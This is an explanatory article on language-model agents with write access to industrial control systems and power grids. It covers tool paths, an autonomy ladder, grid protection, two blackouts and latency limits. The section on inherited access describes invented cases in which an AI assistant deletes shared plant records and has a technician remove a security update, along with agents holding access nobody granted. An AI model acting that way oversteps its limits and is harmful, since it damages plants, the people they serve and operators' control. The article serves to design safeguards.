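# Language-model agents in industrial control systems and critical infrastructure

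## Industrial control systems and what it means to give an agent write access

An industrial control system is the set of controllers, networks and operator stations that run a physical process such as a power grid, a water network or an assembly line. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), which covers every computer that monitors or changes physical equipment, including those that unlock office doors. OT once ran on its own hardware and protocols, isolated from other systems. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how plants have since adopted ordinary operating systems, Ethernet and remote access, so that OT now resembles office computing and is often connected to it.

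Operators and vendors have begun to put language models on that connection. Some only read plant data, while others have write access, meaning permission to change a target value, issue a command or alter a program. The term is too broad to argue about without more detail, because it covers both a model that may change a target pressure by up to one unit an hour and a model that may replace a controller's whole program.

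### One pumping station, from sensor to operator

*Control Equipment*, a short University of Kentucky guide to water-distribution hardware, lists the usual parts of a station that pumps drinking water into a town's mains. Transmitters measure pressure and flow and convert each reading into a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. The pumps run at a fixed speed on 480 volts. A motor control centre switches that power on and off, and a 110-volt circuit operates the switch.

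A controller sits between the transmitters and the switch. In this example it is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads the sensors, runs a fixed program and sets the outputs in a short, repeating cycle. The Kentucky guide puts a remote terminal unit (RTU) here, but a PLC can do the same job. The program might start a second pump when the pressure leaving the station falls below 60 pounds per square inch (psi) and stop it when the pressure rises above 75 psi, with no action from an operator. Engineers call this closed-loop control, meaning that the measurement determines the next action and the effect of that action shows up in the next measurement.

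Further down the main, a pressure-reducing valve holds its downstream pressure at a setpoint, or target value. A small motor changes the setpoint by turning a screw. In the Kentucky guide's example, the valve adjusts from 30 to 300 psi and the motor takes 270 seconds to cover the full range, so each second moves the setpoint by 1 psi. When an operator enters an increase of 5 psi, the controller closes a contact for five seconds. If the controller or its communication link fails, the valve keeps its last setpoint.

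The operator may be many kilometres away, using supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software to watch and command equipment spread over a wide area. A server in the control centre polls each site at a fixed interval (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), stores and displays the readings, and sends the operator's commands back to the site. Fast automatic loops balance the pressure from second to second. The operator adjusts the targets of those loops, which is called supervisory control.

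The station also has an engineering workstation, the computer an engineer uses to load a new program into the PLC, and a switch on the local panel marked "remote" and "local". In the local position, the switch locks out the controller, and only the pushbuttons on the panel can run the pumps.

### The Purdue model

Theodore Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University drew up the Purdue model in the 1990s as a plan of a whole enterprise, from machinery to head office. Engineers now also use it to divide networks. The levels below follow guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published with seven partner bodies in December 2025. The guidance combines levels 4 and 5. Engineers who separate them usually put a site's business systems at level 4 and the company-wide network at level 5.

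| Level | What sits there | In the water example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Pressure and flow transmitters, pumps, valves |
| 1 | Local controllers: PLCs and RTUs | The station's PLC |
| 2 | Local supervision: SCADA and operator screens | The SCADA server and the operator's display |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision: production management and historians (databases of past readings) | Years of stored pressures and pump hours |
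| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Maintenance planning, billing, email |

According to the same guidance, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. An agent with write access departs from that arrangement because it changes things at the lower levels. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels. There should therefore be several machines between a model in the business network and the PLC, and a check can be added at each one.

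### How a language model reaches a pump

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools so it can take a series of actions towards a goal. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a cycle of perception, reasoning and action in which the model receives information, selects a tool, receives the result, and repeats until it reaches the goal. An agent at the water company, asked why pressure drops every evening, might read the pressure, then the flow, then last month's pump hours before answering.

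Language-model agents usually communicate with industrial equipment through two standards, OPC UA and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OPC UA is a common language for industrial equipment. A server, often on the PLC itself, presents the machine's data as a tree of nodes. Some nodes are variables that a client can read or write, and some are methods that a client can call, such as "start". MCP does a similar job for the language model. As *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) explains, an MCP server publishes a list of functions with descriptions, and an agent can discover and call them at run time without having been trained on them. Combining the two standards makes a node in a PLC available as a function that a chatbot can call.

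Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based HMI*, built this link to a Siemens S7-1500, a widely used industrial PLC, with four variables that included a motor speed and a temperature. The model's standing instructions listed each variable's name, OPC UA address and data type, along with the server's address and any login details. The model also had three tools: one to read a variable, one to overwrite it, and one to adjust it by an amount or a percentage, so that the model never had to do the arithmetic.

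The operator types a request to lower the temperature by 10 per cent. The model, which may run on a local machine or in a distant data centre, replies with the name of a tool and its arguments. Ordinary Python code then connects to the PLC and makes the change. The code returns the result to the model, which either answers the operator or calls another tool.

The model never accesses the PLC directly. It outputs text, and code acts on that text, so it matters where limits are placed. A dictionary in the instructions can list the variables that exist, but only the tool's code or the permissions on the OPC UA server can block a call that names a different address.

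*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that enforces some limits in code. The prototype, which was run only against simulated equipment, offers MCP tools for several industrial protocols. A configuration flag can disable all writes, and the model receives a structured refusal that it can distinguish from a broken connection. For Modbus, an older protocol that stores values in numbered registers, the adapter also rejects any number outside 0 to 65,535, the range a 16-bit register can hold. This check would accept a pressure target of 40,000, so a useful limit has to come from someone who knows what pressure the pipes can withstand.

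### A ladder of access

People who run computer networks have faced the same question of degree. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents in network and cloud operations, models autonomy as a ladder on which rung *k* is a triple:

$$A_k = (R_k,\ W_k,\ G_k)$$

Here *R* is the set of tools that only query, *W* the set of tools that change something, and *G* the set of gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as range checks, approvals and rules for undoing a change. Two agents with identical tools can thus hold quite different amounts of power. In a physical plant it makes sense to let the rungs follow the equipment:

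1. Reading data. The agent looks through the station's history and reports that pump 2 has run longer each night this month. It may be wrong, but nothing moves.
2. Recommending. The agent proposes lowering the valve's overnight setpoint by 3 psi. An operator enters the change or ignores it.
3. Writing a setpoint within limits. The agent itself moves the setpoint from 60 to 58 psi, and code outside the model refuses anything below 50 or above 70.
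4. Issuing a discrete command. The agent starts pump 2, or closes a valve.
5. Changing controller logic. The agent rewrites the rule in the PLC that stops the pumps when the pressure on their inlet side falls too low.
6. Changing the safety system. The agent raises the pressure at which a separate trip device cuts power to the pumps, whatever the PLC is doing.

The pumping station in the top-rung example is more likely to have a simple trip than a safety instrumented system (SIS), which uses separate sensors, logic and valves or breakers to bring a process to a safe state. NIST notes that these systems are typical of chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants.

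The ladder ranks actions by how many safeguards remain to catch a mistake. An operator can reject a bad recommendation. The limit check, and then the PLC's own program, can stop a bad setpoint. A condition in that program may still block a bad command. A change to the program can delete that condition, and a change to the safety system can remove the device that would have acted when everything else had failed. The ladder does not rank actions by damage, since a command to the wrong breaker can injure someone, while a new program for the yard lights probably cannot.

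*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes the third rung in detail on real equipment, an air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The agent there can change setpoints only through a single write path, where the same code checks every command in the same order. It checks whether the variable is on the list for this run, whether the value is in the permitted range, and whether a person has written to the plant recently. It then applies the limits that the plant's software sets for any automated change: absolute bounds, the size of a single step, the total change per hour and overall, and a waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the code writes the value and reads it back. It logs every command, whether accepted or refused. The limits on total change guard against an agent that takes fifty small steps in the same wrong direction, each of which would be allowed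 on its own.

Software can cap the size of a setpoint, but a discrete command such as "Start pump 2" has no size to cap. Whether the command is right depends on the state of the station at that moment, so software has to check conditions, such as whether the outlet valve is open. This is the main reason to give commands their own rung above setpoints.

Changes to logic differ again because they outlast the agent's session. The PLC runs the edited logic on every cycle until someone notices the change. Many PLCs have a physical key switch for this reason, and NIST recommends leaving it in the "Run" position except during programming. Edits to a safety system can go unnoticed even longer, since the system doesn't intervene during normal operation. The joint guidance says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT.

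In *Agentic AI in OT*, Krans and Idzikowski (2026), two engineers at an automation company, outline a shorter progression. It starts with agents that monitor and notify, moves to recommendations that staff test in simulation, and ends with an agent that updates control logic in real time. They place most industrial deployments in July 2026 at the first stage, where an agent flags a pattern and a person decides. That stage corresponds to the two lowest rungs here. Their scheme has no separate stage for setpoints and single commands, although much of the practical choice involves them.

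### Access that nobody granted

In every arrangement so far, someone deliberately gave the agent access. An agent can also inherit access from its user. An assistant on a laptop normally runs inside the logged-in user's session, with that user's permissions. If the user is a control engineer, those permissions may give the assistant access to SCADA dashboards, remote-access portals and the software that programs PLCs.

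*Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion piece by Krans and Idzikowski in the trade magazine Manufacturing Business Technology, describes two invented cases. In the first, an engineer asks an AI assistant to make his laptop faster, and it deletes large folders that appear unused. Some of them are on a shared plant drive, accessible through his remote session, and contain production records that the company has to keep. In the second, a technician loses her connection to a remote engineering system after a software update. She removes the update on the assistant's recommendation, which restores the connection but also reopens the security hole that the update had closed. The cases are not evidence of how often such things happen, but they show that an assistant can cause harm without an attacker or any decision to deploy AI. Krans and Idzikowski also write that engineers and operators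 are already trying out AI tools on their own, often without any rules from their employers about critical systems.

An inherited agent is on the same rung of the ladder as its user. If the user is an engineer who maintains PLC programs, that is the fifth rung, though the company may believe it has no agents above the first. The inherited agent also lacks the gates in *Narrow and Deep*, where the write path works because the agent has no other path. An assistant on an engineer's desktop is subject only to the checks the plant built for engineers, which assume that a trained person is reading the screen.

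Granted and inherited access can also be hard to tell apart. Hofmann and colleagues see an advantage of MCP in letting a company host the tools centrally, so that any language model in any department could read and write PLC data. But a server that one team set up for one supervised agent then gives the same access to every other agent that can reach it and has the login details.

### Why a wrong action here differs from a wrong action in an office

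An agent can do real damage in office software, and deleted files are not always recoverable, but most such software has an undo command, a backup or an earlier version. The gates in network operations also depend on being able to reverse a change, since they involve trying it on a small part of the system first and rolling it back if something breaks. A single pumping station has no small part to test on, and rolling back a change there restores the number in the register but does not put water back into the main or repair a burst pipe. A replacement motor may take weeks to arrive. Some changes do reverse cleanly, such as a setpoint moved by 1 psi and returned an hour later, which is a large part of the case for small steps.

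Another difference is that an agent can cause harm by issuing the right commands too quickly, even if the same commands spread over an hour would cause none. The Kentucky guide mentions control valves geared so slowly that they can take ten minutes to open fully, because faster movement sends pressure surges through the network. A control centre that polls the station once a minute may not learn of a surge until it has passed.

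Shutting down a process can also be unsafe. NIST notes that plants often cannot reboot a misbehaving system as an office would, because many processes run continuously and operators plan outages days or weeks ahead. An agent that shuts down the pumps as a precaution leaves the town without water pressure. Trouble in one system can also spread to others. NIST describes how the loss of a microwave link in a grid's SCADA network could take a generator offline, cut power to a substation, and then cause a wide blackout that affects the water works and pipelines that depend on the grid.

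All of this can hurt people who have never seen the control system. In the joint guidance, "safety" always means physical safety, and the examples are dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic. NIST likewise ranks human life first among OT priorities and the process itself second, whereas an office network would prioritize its data.

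## Grid controls that already act without people

Much of the power grid runs without a person approving each action. Relays disconnect lines, governors change the output of power stations, and load-shedding devices cut power to whole districts, often before an operator could read the alarm. Supporters of giving agents write access can therefore argue that an autonomous agent would bring nothing new to the grid, and that utilities should judge it as they judge any other controller. The strength of that argument depends on how the existing controls work and why engineers trust them.

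### Five controls, from milliseconds to minutes

A protective relay measures current and voltage at one end of a line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a short circuit. The most common kind on transmission lines divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance falls, and it falls further when the fault is closer. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 blackout, describes three zones of protection. For a fault in zone 1, which covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line, the relay trips the breaker without delay. Zone 2 extends slightly past the far end and has a short delay. Zone 3 extends well beyond the line and has a delay of one or two seconds, so that the relay acts only if the equipment closer to the fault has failed.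 The fastest trips take less than 0.1 seconds.

Governors respond to a mismatch between generation and demand. A grid's frequency, 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, follows the speed of its generators, which slow down when demand exceeds supply. The governor on each machine measures that speed and admits more steam or water as it drops. With a typical setting, a fall of 3 Hz would raise output by the machine's full capacity, so a fall of 0.06 Hz raises it by 2 per cent of capacity. European rules require this response to begin within 2 seconds and to be complete within 30, according to an early analysis of the Iberian blackout by FAU (2025), a German university. Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency somewhat low, because the extra output lasts only while the speed is below normal.

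Automatic generation control (AGC) makes up the remainder. Each control area on the grid has a computer that calculates the area control error (ACE), in megawatts:

$$ACE = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S)$$

*NI* is the area's net exports and *F* the frequency, with *A* for actual and *S* for scheduled. *B* is the area's frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. (The North American version also corrects for metering errors.) For example, suppose an area with a *B* of −100 is scheduled to export 500 MW. One of its generators fails, exports fall to 400 MW and the frequency drops to 59.98 Hz. The ACE is −100 − 20, or −120 MW, so AGC raises output by 120 MW. If the generator had failed in a neighbouring area instead, the same dip in frequency would have led local governors to add about 20 MW. Exports would have risen to 520 MW, the ACE would have been zero, and AGC would have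 left the neighbour's AGC to replace the lost output. AGC sends new targets to power stations every few seconds and takes minutes to finish a correction.

If the frequency keeps falling, underfrequency load shedding begins. Relays at substations measure the frequency locally and disconnect customers in blocks as it drops past fixed thresholds. In North America the first threshold is commonly 59.5 or 59.3 Hz, and the relays disconnect a block within a few tenths of a second. Planners decide long in advance which districts to disconnect.

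Remedial action schemes handle events for which a local measurement would come too late. Suppose engineers find that losing two parallel lines from a group of hydroelectric dams would make the grid unstable unless some of the dams' generators also stopped. They build a scheme that detects when both lines open and trips those generators, usually in a fraction of a second. Schemes that protect a line from overheating can take longer. All of these schemes act only in events that their designers specified.

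### How little time there is

When a power station suddenly disconnects, the missing energy comes at first out of the spinning machines. Engineers describe that store with the inertia constant *H*, the number of seconds for which it could supply the system's full rating *S*. If ΔP is the lost power and f₀ the normal frequency, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{\Delta P \cdot f_0}{2 \cdot H \cdot S}$$

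On a 60 Hz system rated at 100 GVA (gigavolt-amperes, here roughly gigawatts) with an *H* of 4 seconds, the machines store 400 gigajoules. A loss of 2 GW drains 0.5 per cent of that each second. Because the energy depends on the square of the speed, the frequency falls by half that percentage, 0.25 per cent or 0.15 Hz a second. If nothing responds, it falls 0.5 Hz in about 3.3 seconds, and load shedding may begin. Governors that start within 2 seconds may slow the fall before then.

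On a grid where solar panels have replaced many spinning machines, the inertia constant *H* might be 2 seconds. Losing 5 GW would then make the frequency fall by 0.75 Hz a second. It would be down 0.5 Hz in about 0.7 seconds, before the European rule requires a governor to have started responding. That is too fast for an operator to step in, or for a language model that takes a second or more to reply.

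### What earns these controls their autonomy

The grid needs automation for its speed, but a fast device could still be dangerous. Engineers accept these controls partly because each has a narrow trigger. A load-shedding relay reads only the frequency, and its action is fixed because it can open only its own breaker. Engineers have already simulated how the grid responds to that action at the chosen setting, and they can test the relay by feeding it known signals and checking its response against the setting. AGC fits this description least well because it keeps sending different targets, but the same readings and settings always produce the same result.

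These devices also operate often enough for the industry to know how frequently they go wrong. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, tracks the misoperation rate of protection systems by region. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the rate as misoperations divided by all protection system operations. WECC, which is responsible for the western grid, counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3 per cent. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports that the rate in the MRO region, in the middle of the continent, was nearly 6 per cent in 2024, its lowest in six years.

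About one operation in twenty is an error, which is a surprisingly high rate for equipment that nobody supervises. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found from NERC's data that most of the errors are unnecessary trips, and that incorrect settings are the leading cause of those on lines. The grid can tolerate unnecessary trips because planners design it to survive the loss of any single major component. On an ordinary day, a false trip removes one line and the others carry its power.

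The same error does more harm when other equipment has already failed. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* reports that 34 of the 60 transmission-related events NERC recorded in 2024 involved misoperations. NERC (2026) planned to publish its first annual analysis of such cases, written for protection engineers, by the end of 2026.

### August 2003: relays that did what their settings required

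On 14 August 2003, transmission lines in northeast Ohio began to fail shortly after 15:00, several of them because they had touched untrimmed trees. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay opened the 345-kilovolt Sammis-Star line, although the line had no short circuit. The line was loaded above its emergency rating and its voltage was below normal, so the ratio of voltage to current (V/I) had fallen into the range that the relay treated as a distant fault.

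In the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays that their owners had set to behave like zone 3 relays. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that all of these relays had operated according to their settings. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down and tens of millions of people had no electricity.

The Task Force also considered what would have happened if those relays had waited. An overloaded line sags as it heats up, and it might have taken 20 or 30 minutes to sag far enough to touch something. One Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. A delay of 15 minutes to an hour might have let operators recognize the problem and disconnect some customers in Ohio. The Task Force was certain that the relays "greatly expanded and accelerated" the spread of the blackout, though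 it did not blame them for causing it.

Automatic load shedding around Cleveland that afternoon cut off about 1,750 MW of demand in eleven seconds, too little to stop the frequency from falling. In Michigan, a breaker opened and automatically reclosed less than a second later with the two sides 70 degrees out of phase. No device at that breaker checked the angle. Reconnecting generators that far out of phase can damage them, though investigators found no evidence of damage.

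Some of the same equipment also contained the blackout. Line trips stopped the disturbance from spreading further by separating the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid, and fast load shedding helped keep most of New England supplied. Slower relays would therefore not necessarily have been better.

### April 2025: defences against a different emergency

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because the voltage rose too high. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first European blackout of its kind. The times below come from that report, except those in the last two rows, which come from accounts of the same investigation in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Digital Substation.

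| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | Blackout |

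Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth in each cycle without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. When protection systems disconnected a plant, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the higher voltage then tripped other plants.

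Many of those trips came too early. Digital Substation reports that at least ten did not comply with the applicable requirements, and that some units tripped instantly on a voltage measured away from their grid connection point. But according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips around the time of the collapse.

The automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but did not help, because it was meant for a shortage of generation. It may have made matters worse, since disconnecting customers leaves the lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. In a simulation of the event, *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) found that voltages at the plants climbed to 31 per cent above nominal as load was shed, and the remaining plants tripped. The simulated region separated from its neighbours 4.1 seconds after the first trip. In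 reality, the lines to France opened 5.1 seconds after the first Badajoz trip. Voltage rose more slowly beforehand in the simulation than it did in Spain, so the simulation is better evidence for the mechanism than for the exact size of the effect.

Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and about 58 per cent of their capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators had to switch the rest on by hand, and they ran out of time. They had disconnected some of it only minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors and checks on generators' protection settings. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that even more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe, so the frequency formula is of little use for understanding this collapse.

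### Which of these properties an agent could have

Code outside the model can limit an agent to a narrow trigger and a fixed action. It might call the agent only when a line's load passes 95 per cent of its rating, and accept only three possible replies. But with one trigger and one action there is nothing to decide, and a simple comparison circuit would act faster. An agent is more useful when the cause of a problem is unclear, for example when hundreds of alarms arrive at once, but a narrow trigger would exclude those cases.

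Engineers can study an agent's effects in advance if they analyze the actions it is permitted to take instead of the model's reasoning. If the agent can only adjust one setpoint between two limits, they can simulate both limits and the range between them. Switching is much harder to cover, because an agent that may open or close any of 20 breakers can produce 2²⁰ arrangements, about a million, before accounting for order and timing. A remedial action scheme avoids this problem by tying a specified event to a specified response.

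Planners also have to know that a device exists before they can study it. Spain's grid operators could not see most of the rooftop solar that tripped. The American Public Power Association, citing NERC's 2026 review, reports that data-centre customers in North America twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW in 2025. Agents that manage large customers' equipment could affect the grid in a similar way without access to a utility's controls.

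A technician testing a relay knows the correct response, but several responses to a confused set of alarms may be defensible. A utility could still replay old emergencies in a simulator and have experts score an agent's responses. It would need about 70 independent trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate was below the western region's 4.3 per cent. To show a rate below one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000, and it would have to repeat the trials when the vendor changed the model.

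Those numbers hold only if errors are independent, and in 2003 they were not. The Task Force called the zone 2 and 3 relays "the common mode of failure" because so many of them responded to overload in the same way within minutes. Copies of one language model in several control rooms could also share a weakness. The relays' everyday error rate is tolerable because false trips usually happen one at a time. An agent with access to many breakers could make several errors at once unless code limited it to one change at a time, each studied beforehand.

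The precedent therefore supports autonomy within studied limits but offers little support for letting an agent choose freely among breakers. It also leaves room for agents that work more slowly than these automatic controls. In 2003, an hour passed between the first line failures in the Ohio sequence and the Sammis-Star trip. In 2025, the grid showed oscillations from 12:03, and operators' efforts to calm them raised the voltage. In either case, an agent could have had time to compare options and warn an operator. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* describes such a design from a US national laboratory, in which a language-model tool proposes a change to AGC and waits for the operator to approve or reject it.

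## Response time and predictability in closed-loop control

Whether a process can rely on a slow agent depends on the agent's longest response time as well as its usual one. A controller is deterministic in the real-time sense if it produces the right output by a guaranteed deadline every time. If the deadline is 100 milliseconds, a device that always takes 80 milliseconds meets this standard, but one that averages 5 milliseconds and takes 3 seconds once a day does not.

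Programmers also use "determinism" in a sense unrelated to timing. *Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) defines it as having a single outcome for a given starting state and inputs. A plant needs both kinds of determinism, because the same readings should lead to the same action and the action should arrive on time.

### How a PLC meets its deadlines

Engineers call each pass through a PLC's repeating cycle a scan. The PLC first copies all its inputs into memory, so that a reading cannot change during the calculation. It then runs its program from top to bottom, sets the outputs, handles communications and starts again. A scan commonly takes between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds. If the pressure at the pumping station falls just after the PLC has read its inputs, the program doesn't register the fall until the next scan, and the command to the pump can come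 almost two scans late. With scans of at most 20 milliseconds, the delay is up to 40 milliseconds, plus whatever the sensor and the switch add.

Engineers can promise such a figure because the program has a fixed set of instructions and, if they wrote it properly, no loop that could run indefinitely. The program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on a given processor for any input. Engineers calculate this from the longest path through the code, or measure many runs and add a margin. They also limit jitter, the variation in timing between cycles. A controller that calculates the pressure's rate of change often assumes a constant interval between readings, so irregular intervals make the result wrong.

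A watchdog timer protects against errors in the estimate. The controller must reset the timer on every scan. If a scan exceeds the limit, which might be 150 milliseconds, the PLC typically stops its program and puts the outputs into a preset state, so even this failure has a known time limit and result.

Deadlines differ between plants, but these values are typical:

| Task | Time available | Times it fits into a 4-second reply |
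|---|---|---|
| Updating a motor's position in a machine tool | 1 millisecond | 4,000 |
| Deciding to trip a transmission line | 20 milliseconds | 200 |
| Correcting the pressure in a pipe | 0.25 seconds | 16 |
| Adjusting the temperature of a building | 5 minutes | Less than once |

### How long language models take

A language model normally writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. Response time therefore depends on the length of the reply, which nobody knows in advance. Models that reason before answering also write a long stretch of intermediate text. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, measured the wait for the first token of the answer from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 3 seconds on the lowest effort setting and 200 seconds on the highest.

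Load on the provider's servers can affect response time as much as the model does. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same questions to several hosted models once an hour for five days, with output limited to 512 tokens. Response times for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model, ranged from 6.5 to 450 seconds. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was much steadier, with a standard deviation under 4 per cent of its mean. Paying OpenAI for priority service cut GPT-4o's average from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds and reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

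Those models are now old, but the causes of delay apply to newer ones too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists input and output length, queuing, how the provider groups requests, and the network. Load might affect the answer as well as the delay. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) raises the possibility that busy providers shorten prompts or send requests to compressed versions of a model, which would make its quality depend on the time of day.

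A plant can avoid the provider's queue and the internet connection by running a small model on its own computer. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a median of 0.26 seconds per turn for a model with 8 billion parameters on a local graphics processor, and 1.74 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6 over the internet. Small models can still be slow. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters controlled a simulated heating system and took 3.84 seconds per decision. It wrote out its reasoning each time and sometimes had to try again after a checker rejected its answer. GPT-4o took 4.50 seconds in the same arrangement.

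Average and median response times don't guarantee that a model will meet a deadline, and neither does the slowest measured run. Prahlad and colleagues ran three sizes of Llama 3 on a workstation as a driving coach for a simulated car, limiting each reply to 30 tokens. They timed 300 runs of each model and set its deadline at the slowest run: 186 milliseconds for the smallest, 250 for the middle one and 613 for the largest. The models still missed some deadlines once the simulation was running. Prahlad and colleagues attribute this to overhead from the surrounding program, calls every 100 milliseconds, and slower replies when the car's speed changed quickly. Slower replies during rapid changes would be a particular problem in a plant, because that is when a controller is most needed. The smallest model was the fastest, but it also failed to stop the car at a stop sign.

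A local model can also delay other programs. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) describes a simulated chip that ran motor control alongside a language model. The motor control missed 74 per cent of its deadlines because the chip could not interrupt the model's long calculations. Faster memory alone reduced this only to 72 per cent. Installing a model on a controller's own processor could therefore disrupt a control loop that the model has no permission to access.

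None of these tests used an industrial controller. Prahlad and colleagues used a high-end graphics card, which a control cabinet is unlikely to contain, so a model of the same size could well be slower in a plant.

### What delay does to a loop

A feedback loop corrects an error by acting in the opposite direction. If the correction comes late enough, the error has already reversed, and the correction makes it larger.

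Engineers calculate how much delay a loop can tolerate from its crossover frequency and its phase margin. The crossover frequency, ω, is roughly the fastest disturbance that the loop can still correct. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can bear at that frequency before it becomes unstable, measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. Designers often aim for 45 to 60 degrees. A delay of τ seconds uses up

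$$\varphi = \omega\,\tau \cdot \frac{180}{\pi}$$

degrees of that margin. Suppose a language model controls the pressure in a pipe, in a loop with a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second. One cycle at that frequency lasts 12.6 seconds, so a delay of 5 seconds is 40 per cent of a cycle, or about 143 degrees. That is more than twice the usual margin. The pressure would swing further with each cycle until the valve reached the end of its travel.

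If the same model controlled the temperature of a large building, with a crossover frequency of 0.001 radians per second, a cycle would last an hour and three quarters, and the 5-second delay would reduce the phase margin by 0.3 degrees. With a phase margin of 60 degrees, the pressure loop could tolerate about 2 seconds of delay and the building's loop about 17 minutes. Even the 450-second reply that Bian and colleagues recorded would reduce the building loop's margin by only 26 degrees.

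The interval between the agent's actions also adds delay. Each output stays in force until the next one, and holding a value for a given period has about the same effect on phase as a delay of half that period. An agent that adjusts the building's heating every 30 minutes therefore adds about 15 minutes of delay, or 52 degrees of phase lag. A 200-second reply adds another 11 degrees, which uses up the remaining phase margin. The operator could recover most of the margin by calling the agent every 10 minutes.

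The formula assumes a constant delay, but the delay of hosted models varies. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) point out that control theory already has methods for variable delays and lost messages, developed for controllers that communicate over networks. Those methods generally need an upper limit on the delay. Ordinary code can impose one by discarding any reply that takes more than, for instance, 60 seconds.

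A discarded reply, like a dropped connection, leaves the previous setting in force. This is usually harmless for a few minutes, but may not be overnight. If the pumping station's agent lowers the pressure at midnight and then loses its connection, the low setting could still be in force when demand rises in the morning. Each setting therefore needs an expiry time, after which the PLC returns to a default. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies, similarly recommends a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual control.

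Experiments in physical control also show that delay can cause further delay. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had a cloud-hosted model run two small laboratory heaters. Decisions took 34 seconds on average and 73 at worst, compared with an average of 12 seconds on a simulated copy that waited for the model. The real heaters kept running while the model worked, so the temperatures drifted from the readings in its prompt. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute much of the extra time to this mismatch, which led to more rejected answers and more attempts.

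### Whether language models must stay out of closed loops

Response time alone is enough to rule out language models for fast control loops. Du and Chan class millisecond control by language models as infeasible. The same problem arises in telecoms, where *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) describes control loops of 10 milliseconds to 1 second as too fast for current models once the time to build a prompt and call tools is included.

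Better hardware could weaken that objection. Much of the unpredictability comes from long replies and shared servers. The robot controller in *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* avoids long replies by scoring a fixed list of options in a single pass through the model. In simulation, robots completed about 88 per cent of their tasks with the single-pass delay and with delays up to five times as long. Completion fell to 52 per cent at ten times the delay and 28 per cent at twenty times, and models that write out an answer fall in that range. A single pass on a dedicated chip involves nearly the same arithmetic each time, so engineers might be able to bound its duration, though they still could not guarantee that the model would pick the right option.

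Latency does not rule out using language models in slow supervisory loops. The nine agencies cite both safety and latency when they advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. In a building that can wait 17 minutes, only the safety reason applies, so opponents of closed-loop control there have to argue that the model will make bad decisions.

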